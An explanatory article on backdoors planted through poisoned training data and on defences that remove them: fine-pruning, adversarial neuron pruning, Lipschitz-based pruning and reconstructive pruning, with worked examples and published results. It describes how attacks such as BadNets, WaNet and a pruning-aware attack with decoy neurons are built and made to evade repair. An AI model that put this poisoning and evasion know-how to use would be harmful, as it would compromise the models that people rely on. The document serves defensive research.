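# Pruning, fine-tuning and distillation as ways to remove backdoors from neural networks

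## Backdoors and the task of repairing a model without knowing the trigger

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or other change that an attacker chose in advance. The model then gives the attacker's answer, but otherwise works as its owner expects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the attack for image classifiers in *BadNets*. They planted a backdoor in a network that reads US traffic signs, stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

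Some defences search the training data for tampered examples, some try to reconstruct the trigger, and some filter inputs while the model is in use. Others try to change the trained model so that any backdoor it may contain no longer works, without first finding the trigger. Researchers call this purification, mitigation or repair. The main methods are pruning (switching off parts of the network), fine-tuning (continuing the training on trusted data), distillation (training one model to imitate another) and moving or averaging the model's weights.

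### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. Suppose an attacker wants to be able to make a network classify any picture as "airplane", the target class. The attacker picks 2,500 training photographs at random from the other classes, paints a white 3×3-pixel square in the lower right corner of each, and changes each label to "airplane". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker altered, is 5%. Someone then trains a network as usual on the full training set, including the altered photographs.

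Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping step as a formula:

x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

Here x is the clean image, p is the pattern, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask m is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere. If m is instead a small constant over the whole image, the formula gives a faint overlay.

An image classifier is a stack of layers made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations of layer i are aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), with weights w, constants b and non-linear function φ. In convolutional networks, long the usual kind for images, a layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image.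 All the neurons that share a filter form a channel, which is roughly a map of where one feature occurs in the image. The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

Training sets a network's weights by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels. The training program takes a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

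A photograph of a frog with a white square and the label "airplane" has a high loss because nothing in the frog supports the label. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out that training responds most strongly to such images. The square is the only visible feature that the 2,500 altered photographs share. Weights that turn a square into "airplane" lower the loss on all of them and barely raise it on the other 47,500, which have no square. The paper also reports an attack that stamped the square only on images that already belonged to the target class and left the labels unchanged. The network could then classify the images by their content, so it gained little from using the square. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack passed 50% success for only one class.

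An attacker can succeed with far fewer than 2,500 images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned samples to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, without knowledge of the model or the rest of the data. Most laboratory tests of defences poison a much larger share of the training data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) still uses a default rate of 10%.

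A backdoor hardly affects ordinary test results. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that poisoning the training data raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points. With a single bright pixel as the trigger, the network gave at least 99.91% of triggered images the attacker's label.

### What the defender has and lacks

A victim may train on a poisoned public dataset, hire an outside company that plants the backdoor during training, or download a ready-made model that already contains one. In the last two cases, the victim may see little or none of the training data. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that the programme concentrated on finished models for this reason, since organisations get them from vendors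 and open repositories. They add that throwing away a large and expensive model on suspicion is often impractical, which is why repair is needed.

The defender has the model's weights and can run, inspect and change the model. The defender also has a clean set, a small collection of trusted, correctly labelled examples. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test suite for attacks and defences, gives its fine-tuning methods 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10.

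*SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned images in a dataset, assumes no knowledge of the trigger, the target class, the type of attack, the poisoning rate, or whether the dataset is poisoned at all. Its defender does have the training data and control over training, both of which a defender who receives only a finished model lacks. Work on language models makes much the same assumptions about what the defender knows, though *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) assumes the defender also knows what kind of misbehaviour the attacker wants.

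It may be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor. A 2022 proof showed that an attacker can, in some cases, plant one that no defender can detect without breaking standard cryptography. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) start from this result in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and show that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

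Their simplest illustration is a program that adds numbers (modulo some n) but errs on a scattered 15% of inputs. To find x + y, one draws a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two answers. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without identifying the bad inputs. The proofs for learned models require the true labels to follow a simple mathematical rule, such as lying close to a linear or polynomial function. There is no guarantee that the labels of photographs of frogs and ships follow such a rule, so the evidence for repair methods for image networks comes from experiments instead.

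Since the defender cannot know whether a model is backdoored, a repair has to leave a clean model working about as well as before, just as handwashing does no harm to clean hands.

### Two measures, one of them out of the defender's reach

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images on which the model does what the attacker wants. Turner and colleagues define it as

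Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

where f is the model, T applies the trigger, and y is the true class. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, because an airplane with a white square that comes out as "airplane" is no success for the attacker.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class, so in the running example the attack success rate is a share of the 9,000 that do not show airplanes. Suppose a defender receives the backdoored model and tries three repairs, with these invented results:

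| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 93% | 99% |
| After a timid repair | 92.5% | 97% |
| After a good repair | 92% | 2% |
| After a ruinous repair (answers "ship" to everything) | 10% | 0% |

Identifying the good repair requires both attack success rate and clean accuracy. It reduces the number of triggered images classified as the attacker's class from 8,910 of 9,000 to 180. Someone who looked only at attack success rate would choose the ruined network, which never answers "airplane" but is useless. On clean accuracy alone, the best choice would be to leave the model unrepaired.

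The defender can measure clean accuracy by running the model on trusted images. Measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger and the target class, which the defender does not have. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) note in *Fine-Pruning* that a defender who switches off neurons one after another cannot tell when the backdoor stops working, and has to decide when to stop by watching clean accuracy. Researchers can report attack success rates in published experiments because they planted the backdoors themselves.

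Neither measure is complete. A repaired model may stop calling the frog an airplane and call it a truck, so Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their correct label back. They combine the drop in attack success and the drop in clean accuracy into one score as well, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

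In the example, the good repair scores 0.98, the ruined network 0.58 and the timid repair 0.51. The closeness of the last two scores is a reason to read clean accuracy and attack success rate separately. Clean accuracy is also an average, so it can hide damage to particular classes. A low attack success rate may mean only that the backdoor no longer responds to its original trigger, while remaining in the weights. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests this possibility.

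### The attacks and image collections used in experiments

The same few attacks come back in nearly every evaluation of repair methods:

- **BadNets** stamps one fixed, visible patch on every poisoned image, as in the running example.
- **Blended**, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a fixed pattern faintly into the image instead of pasting it on top.
- **WaNet**, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds nothing to the picture and bends it very slightly; on CIFAR-10 it reached 99.55% attack success with 94.15% clean accuracy.
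- **SSBA**, by Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, hides a short string in each image as invisible noise, so the trigger differs from image to image.
- **Input-Aware**, the 2020 attack by Nguyen and Tran, trains a second network to draw a separate trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image is meant to fail on any other.
- **Clean-label attacks** leave every label correct. The version by Turner and his co-authors, usually called LC, distorts images of the target class until they are hard to classify, so that the network falls back on the patch. Another, known as SIG and introduced in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), lays a faint wave pattern over them.

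WaNet and Input-Aware require control of the training process, while the other attacks require only access to the data. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) treats control of training as a general requirement for triggers that vary with the input, and concludes that such attacks mainly threaten people who download ready-made models. SSBA is an exception because it varies the trigger by altering only the data. Clean-label attacks keep the correct labels because wrong ones can expose the attack. Turner and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000 and sorted the set by the loss of a model trained on trusted data. About 20 of the mislabelled images were among the 300 with the highest loss.

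Most of the experiments draw on four image collections. Wu and colleagues measured the accuracies below for a normally trained PreAct-ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network that many of these studies use.

| Collection | Content | Classes | Training / test images | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects and living things | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 70.97% |
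| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | 98.11% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Varied photographs | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 57.81% |

The networks in these tests took images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Wu and colleagues found that most defences scored clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets.

### Where the backdoor sits

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to make an assumption about how the network stores the backdoor. Pruning makes sense if the backdoor occupies a few neurons or channels that aren't needed for the normal task. Fine-tuning on clean images makes sense if it disturbs the weights that carry the backdoor, even though none of the images contains the trigger. Distillation works only if the student can learn the normal task from the teacher without also learning the backdoor. Moving or averaging weights works only if some nearby weight settings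 remove the backdoor while preserving clean accuracy.

There are reasons to doubt that any of these ideas holds in general. Li and colleagues suggest that backdoor neurons looked separate from the others in early experiments because the triggers were simple. A network needs only a few neurons to detect a fixed white square, but may need many more for a trigger that changes with every image. Wu and colleagues describe how each new defence builds on some observation about backdoors, and a later attack soon breaks the defence. A repair method can therefore be trusted only against attacks for which its assumption about the backdoor's location in the network holds.

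## Dormant neurons and the fine-pruning method

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor sits in neurons that the network's normal task does not use. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018, call a neuron dormant when its output is zero and active when it is above zero. A neuron can be dormant on one image and active on the next, so they average each neuron's activation over the defender's clean inputs. For pruning, a neuron counts as dormant if this average is close to zero.

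The idea came from the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues. They compared average activations in the last convolutional layer on clean and triggered signs, and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger left the other neurons' activations unchanged. The network's first layer had no filters dedicated to the trigger, although that of a backdoored network for handwritten digits did. Gu and colleagues suspect this is because signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so the network builds its trigger detector over several layers.

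### The argument for pruning dormant neurons

A network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs must have spare capacity. Liu and colleagues reasoned that the backdoor takes up this spare capacity, and that a defender could therefore remove it by removing whatever the normal task leaves idle. The argument has three premises:

1. The backdoor works through neurons that are dormant on clean inputs.
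2. Removing these neurons costs little clean accuracy.
3. The defender can tell when to stop.

Engineers who pruned networks to make them run faster had already found that they could remove a large share of the neurons without hurting accuracy. Knowing when to stop is harder, because the defender can only measure accuracy on clean images. Stopping when that accuracy starts to fall works if every backdoor neuron is less active on clean images than the neurons the normal task needs, because the backdoor is then removed first.

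Suppose a layer has six channels, with these invented average activations:

| Channel | On clean images | On triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| F | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The defender can measure only the clean activations, and prunes channels from the top of the table down. Removing A and B changes nothing. Removing C disables the backdoor and barely affects clean accuracy. Removing D lowers clean accuracy, so the defender stops. Liu and colleagues saw roughly these three phases in real networks. If the backdoor had used channel F, the defender would have stopped before reaching it.

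### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues reproduced three published attacks. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech-recognition network identified each spoken digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign detector misread signs that had a Post-it note on them. The traffic-sign attack aimed for any wrong answer rather than a particular one, so the researchers defined its success rate as 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs ÷ accuracy on clean signs).

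Their full method has four steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Switch off the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on, checking clean accuracy each time.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on the clean set.

In a convolutional layer, "removing a neuron" means removing a whole channel. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because late layers encode features sparsely, which gives each removal there a larger effect. The first three steps only require running the network. Fine-tuning took a few minutes on high-end graphics processors, whereas training a large model from scratch could take days.

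They first tried pruning without the fine-tuning step. Attack success dropped sharply once they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. When they stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. They describe the pruned networks as immune to the attacks, which is true of the face network but overstates the result for the other two. In those two, the phases were less distinct than in the example above, where the backdoor is gone before accuracy begins to fall.

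They then compared fine-tuning alone with the full method. The starting rates differ by about a point from those they give for pruning.

| Network | Attack success, no repair | After fine-tuning alone | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before → after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| Speech | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% → 87.3% |

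Fine-pruning did at least as well as pruning or fine-tuning alone on every network. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and the traffic-sign detector became more accurate.

### Why fine-tuning barely changes a dormant neuron

Liu and colleagues explain the weak results of fine-tuning alone by the way training updates weights. Take a neuron that receives the activations a from the previous layer, computes z = w·a + b, and outputs h = max(0, z). If L is the loss, the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights is

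∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · 1[z > 0] · a

where 1[z > 0] equals 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a fully dormant neuron, z is zero or negative on every clean image, so this gradient is zero in every batch. The gradient for each outgoing weight contains h as a factor, and h is zero too. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore changes neither the connections into the neuron nor those out of it. A neuron that is only nearly dormant gets small updates.

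Pruning starts with the neurons that have the lowest activations on clean images, so it removes the dormant ones first. Fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning because pruning removes neurons that fine-tuning cannot change, and fine-tuning then restores the accuracy lost in pruning.

The argument does not prove that a backdoor survives fine-tuning, because weights in other layers still change and can alter a dormant neuron's input or the effect of its output. The traffic-sign result fits the argument well, since fine-tuning lowered the attack's success by only seven points. Contrary to the argument, however, fine-tuning alone completely removed the face backdoor.

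### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence, which is still unusual. *SoK* (2025), a review of the evaluations of 183 backdoor defences, found that researchers almost never test a defence against attackers who know about it.

The pruning-aware attack is meant to put clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons. The attacker first trains a network on clean data and prunes its dormant neurons. The attacker then retrains the smaller network on poisoned data, so it has to learn the backdoor with neurons the normal task already uses. If the network cannot learn both, the attacker puts a neuron back and tries again. Finally, because the customer specified the network's size, the attacker restores the remaining pruned neurons and lowers their biases so that they stay inactive on clean inputs.

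The restored neurons are decoys. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were now dormant on both clean and triggered images, and both kinds of image activated the same remaining neurons. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, only 3% to 15% of the layer's neurons were active. Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can share neurons with the normal task if the trigger suppresses neurons that clean images activate, or if the backdoor depends on how strongly a neuron responds, since a neuron's output, max(0, z), has no upper limit.

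A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first, which affects neither accuracy nor the backdoor. After that, each removal also damages the normal task. In face recognition, attack success did not fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. In speech recognition, reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. In traffic sign recognition, attack success stayed high however much the defender pruned. A backdoor therefore does not have to use dormant neurons, and when it doesn't, the defender can no longer take a drop in clean accuracy as a sign of having pruned enough.

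Fine-tuning should work better here, because the neurons that carry the backdoor are active on clean images and so receive gradients. The results support this only in part:

| Network | Fine-tuning alone, ordinary attack | Fine-tuning alone, pruning-aware attack | Fine-pruning, pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 43.5% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 92.1% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

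On traffic signs, fine-tuning was much more effective against the pruning-aware attack, as the gradient argument predicts, but on speech it was slightly less effective. If pruning removed only decoys in the speech network, fine-pruning should also have done about as well there as fine-tuning alone, yet it left 0% attack success while fine-tuning alone left 52%. Gradients evidently explain only part of what happened in these networks.

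Liu and colleagues summarize how attacker and defender fare on the speech recognition task in a utility matrix. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, and the attacker's is the negative of that. For example, fine-tuning against the ordinary attack gives the defender a utility of 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555.

| Defender's choice | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
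| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

The defender is better off with fine-pruning against either attack. The paper also advises an attacker who expects fine-tuning alone to use the ordinary attack, but in this matrix the pruning-aware attack leaves the defender worse off. That advice fits the traffic signs, where the same calculation gives the defender −0.064 against the ordinary attack and 0.453 against the pruning-aware one.

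The matrix covers only two attacks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knows about fine-pruning could look for a third. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker supplied, so the attacker could look for weights close to a setting that has low loss on clean data and still contains the backdoor. The researchers could not rule out that such weights exist. They thought that adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning might help. Enough noise would destroy any backdoor, but at the extreme this amounts to training a new network from scratch.

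### Later attacks that pruning does not remove

Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, describe an attack that lets the attacker choose the target class separately for each image. The attacker trains a second network, g, alongside the classifier. Given an image x and a desired class c, g produces a faint pattern g(c, x), and the attacker submits x + g(c, x). No pixel changes by more than 0.05. With a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, averaged over all wrong classes, and clean accuracy was 94.3%. An attack using a different visible patch for each class succeeded only 48.7% of the time at the same poisoning rate.

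When Doan and colleagues pruned dormant neurons from their backdoored classifiers, attack success fell considerably less than clean accuracy at every pruning ratio. A defender who stops pruning when accuracy drops would therefore leave the backdoor working. This result concerns the pruning step and is weaker evidence against the full method, because in 2018 the defence worked against the pruning-aware attack thanks to the fine-tuning that followed pruning.

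*DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes an attack on vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, that survived both pruning and fine-tuning. The attacker edits the weights of a finished model directly, without data or training. The version tested against defences has three small triggers, and the backdoor responds when an image contains at least two of them. A single neuron in the first block combines the evidence from the triggers. After the researchers pruned neurons in all 12 blocks and fine-tuned the network, the attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time with two triggers, down from 98.3%, and 100% of the time with all three. The very few neurons that control the backdoor are highly active on clean images and rank near the top of their layers, so a defender who prunes the most dormant neurons first is unlikely to reach them.

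Attacks that leave the training labels correct may also avoid dormant neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tests such attacks on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and prunes the second-to-last layer until clean accuracy has dropped by four points. In three of the test settings, attack success did not change. The largest drops elsewhere were 25 and 28 points, but these varied so much between training runs that the paper attributes them to chance. It argues that the network learns the trigger with neurons that clean samples already use, because the attacker changes only the data, not the weights. This does not fully explain the result, since BadNets can also work by changing only data. The experiment also omits fine-tuning, which the paper expects would mainly restore accuracy.

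*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a backdoor that stays inactive until the owner deletes certain training examples from the model. Once active, the backdoor survived pruning until the defender had removed enough neurons to substantially reduce clean accuracy.

Pruning has done no better on object detectors, which locate and name things in an image. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried pruning thresholds from 10% to 90%. On three detectors, attack success eventually fell below 50%, but only because they had stopped working properly. Against attacks that make objects disappear, more pruning raised the success rate, which is unsurprising, since a damaged detector misses more objects anyway.

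### Fine-pruning as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new attacks and defences with fine-pruning, but its results vary a great deal. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested it against 12 existing attacks on CIFAR-10, and seven of them kept a success rate above 70%. They rank it last among four pruning defences, and consider this unsurprising because it follows ordinary pruning practice and was not tailored to backdoors. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, ran it on the same kind of network, a ResNet-18, also with 5% of the training data as the clean set. The two studies share four attacks:

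| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success after fine-pruning, Xu, Liu and colleagues | Success after fine-pruning, Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.7% | 100% |
| Blended | 99.99% | 14.0% |
| WaNet | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Input-Aware | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Fine-pruning failed against BadNets, the attack that inspired it, but worked against two later attacks with much subtler triggers. One would expect the opposite if simple triggers used a few separate neurons and complicated triggers did not. Xu, Liu and colleagues propose that this happens because attacks that barely change the image have to produce a larger change inside the network, which makes them easier to separate from normal behaviour.

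Fine-pruning's effectiveness also depends on the dataset. Iwahana and colleagues found that the attack success rate after fine-pruning, averaged over six attacks, was 19.6% on CIFAR-10, 33.4% on Tiny ImageNet and 65.4% on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. Even the Input-Aware attack kept a 75.6% success rate on GTSRB.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, obtained yet another result for BadNets. They used BackdoorBench's own settings and counted a backdoor as removed if attack success was at most 5%. Fine-pruning removed BadNets in all 11 runs. Against four other attacks, including Blended, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a distillation method removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 runs in total.

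Part of the variation comes from how the attacker's model was trained. Training programs usually take smaller steps towards the end. When Xu and colleagues kept the step size constant while training the BadNets models, the same three methods removed the backdoor in 15 of 33 runs instead of 33 of 33. A defender who receives a finished model cannot control this. The claim that pruning does little harm to accuracy depends on the size of the clean set. On a model that never had a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when it used 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when it used all of it.

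The name "fine-pruning" also covers different procedures. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) prunes a fixed 20% of the channels in each of the later convolutional layers. *CatBack* (2025), which attacks transformers that process tables of data, prunes up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and then fine-tunes for five passes through the data. On one of its two models, this removed the backdoor when the dataset was small and had two classes, but failed on a large dataset and on one with many classes. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) stays closer to the original method and prunes as much as it can within a 2.5% loss of performance.

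Liu and colleagues had to remove at least 68% of the neurons in one layer of their 2018 networks before attack success fell. Other networks may need less pruning, but a fixed limit of 20% could easily stop it before it reaches the backdoor. A failure at that limit is therefore weak evidence against a method that keeps pruning until clean accuracy drops.

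## Pruning the neurons most sensitive to a trigger

Fine-pruning ranks neurons by their average activation on clean images, so it can miss a backdoor in neurons that clean images also activate. Later methods rank neurons by sensitivity instead. A neuron is sensitive if a small change to it, or to its input, has a large effect. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) changes a neuron's weights and measures the effect on the network's predictions. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much a small change to the image could change a neuron's activation. Both start from the observation that a small patch or faint pattern can determine the network's prediction regardless of what else is in the picture, which suggests that some neurons react strongly to small changes.

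Selecting neurons by dormancy and by sensitivity can give different results. This example uses invented numbers for four neurons in a network whose backdoor makes it predict "airplane". Each neuron outputs max(0, weighted input + bias). The weighted input and the bias are then each changed by up to 40%, in whichever direction raises the activation most.

| Neuron | Weighted input | Bias | Activation on clean images | Activation after the change | Outgoing weight to "airplane" | Rise in airplane score |
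|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | −2.4 | 0 | 1.36 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Q | 0.1 | −2.4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| R | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 5 | 4.8 |
| S | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

P is dormant because 2.0 − 2.4 is negative, but the change raises the result to 2.8 − 1.44 = 1.36. Q stays at zero either way. Pruning dormant neurons removes P and Q and may stop before reaching R, while pruning sensitive neurons removes P and R and keeps the other two.

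### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang's method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), applies this kind of change to every neuron at once. With activations a from the previous layer, weights w, bias b and non-linear function φ, a changed neuron outputs

h = φ((1 + δ)(w·a) + (1 + ξ)b)

where δ and ξ are the relative changes to the weights and the bias. A search then looks for the changes, none larger than a limit ε, that most increase the loss on the clean set.

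Wu and Wang ran this search on three networks trained on CIFAR-10: a clean one, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-Aware backdoor. For the same ε, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. They also assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, although none of the images contained a trigger. Because BadNets poisoning makes the target class larger than the others, Wu and Wang also trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data. It was about as robust as the ordinary clean one, which suggests that the imbalance didn't cause the result.

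To decide what to prune, ANP gives each of the n neurons a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It chooses the masks by solving

min over m ∈ [0,1]ⁿ of { α·L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) }

Here w and b are now the weights and biases of the whole network, and m, δ and ξ are lists with one number per neuron. L is the loss on the clean set, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights, or its bias, by that neuron's number. The first term is the masked network's loss, and the second is its loss after the most harmful change allowed. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

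A neuron that clean images need keeps a high mask, because lowering it would raise the first term. A neuron that could do great damage when changed gets a low mask, because that reduces the second term. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, start from random changes δ and ξ, and move them one step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Adjust the masks slightly to lower the combined objective, and repeat from step 2 with a new batch, 2,000 times in all.
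4. Remove every neuron whose mask is below 0.2, and keep the rest with their original weights.

Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's output and would cancel out some of these changes. In such networks, ANP changes and masks the rescaling parameters instead. It does no fine-tuning afterwards. A ResNet-18, the network in most of these experiments, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons in this sense. Wu and Wang attribute the method's modest need for data to its small number of masks.

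They used α = 0.2, ε = 0.4 and 500 clean CIFAR-10 images against six attacks, with these average results:

| Method | Attack success after repair | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| Fine-tuning, smaller steps | 12.4% | 3.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, larger steps | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| ANP | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Before repair, the attacks succeeded 97.6% of the time on average. ANP cut the success rate to less than 1% for every attack except the clean-label attack LC, where it was 4%. The BadNets model lost more accuracy than average, falling from 93.7% to 90.2%. With only 50 clean images, ANP still kept the success rate below 5%.

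### Channel Lipschitz pruning

Zheng and colleagues measure sensitivity without running the network, using Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 10 and two images are a distance d apart, their outputs differ by at most 10d.

Calculating the constant exactly for a deep network is hard, but an upper bound is easy to get. Write σ(W) for the largest factor by which a layer's weights W can stretch any vector. The non-linear function max(0, z) never increases a difference. The factors of successive layers therefore multiply, and for channel k in layer l,

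‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x′)‖ ≤ σ(Wₖ) · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) ⋯ σ(W⁽¹⁾) · ‖x − x′‖

where Fₖ is the function from the image to the channel's output and Wₖ is the channel's own filter. The factors for the earlier layers are the same for every channel in layer l. To compare channels within a layer, it is therefore enough to compare σ(Wₖ). This number depends only on the weights, so the defender needs no images, clean or otherwise.

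To test whether the bound is related to backdoors, Zheng and colleagues planted a BadNets backdoor and measured how much the trigger changed each channel's activation, which they call the trigger-activated change. Most of the channels with extreme changes also had unusually high bounds. A defender without the trigger cannot measure this change but can calculate the bound.

The pruning rule removes every channel for which

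σ(Wₖ) > μ + u·s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σ(Wₖ) across the layer, and u is a number the defender chooses. Suppose a layer has 20 channels, with invented values of 1.0 for ten of them, 1.2 for nine and 4.2 for one. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation 0.684. With u = 3, the cut-off is 1.25 + 3 × 0.684 = 3.30, so the defender removes the channel at 4.2. With u = 5, the cut-off rises to 4.67 and the channel stays.

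With u = 3 on CIFAR-10, the method reduced average attack success over seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. With u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet, it reduced attack success to 1.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point. Repairing a ResNet-18 took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. In the same CIFAR-10 test, average attack success after ANP was 18.2%, mostly because ANP failed against a version of BadNets that shifts every class to the next one.

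### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, expose the backdoor by deliberately damaging the network's normal abilities. Their method, RNP, works in three stages:

1. **Unlearning.** Change all the weights to raise the loss on the clean set, until the network does no better than guessing.
2. **Recovery.** Freeze the damaged weights, give every filter a mask value of 1, and adjust only the masks, between 0 and 1, to lower the loss on the same images.
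3. **Pruning.** Return to the original weights and remove the filters whose masks have fallen below a threshold.

The clean set contains no triggers, so unlearning mostly damages the weights that clean images use. The backdoor survives, and the damaged network tends to put every clean image in the target class. Recovery can only turn down whole filters, and turning down those that push towards the target class is an obvious way to correct the predictions. Li, Lyu and colleagues explain the low masks somewhat differently. In their account, recovery makes the network reuse backdoor neurons to replace lost clean features, so the filters that change most are suspected of carrying the backdoor.

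The method needs both unlearning and recovery before pruning. On a BadNets model, pruning straight after unlearning removed the backdoor but left clean accuracy at 40.5%, while recovery without unlearning left attack success at 100%. Recovery should also work on whole filters, because it undoes the damage from unlearning if it can adjust every weight.

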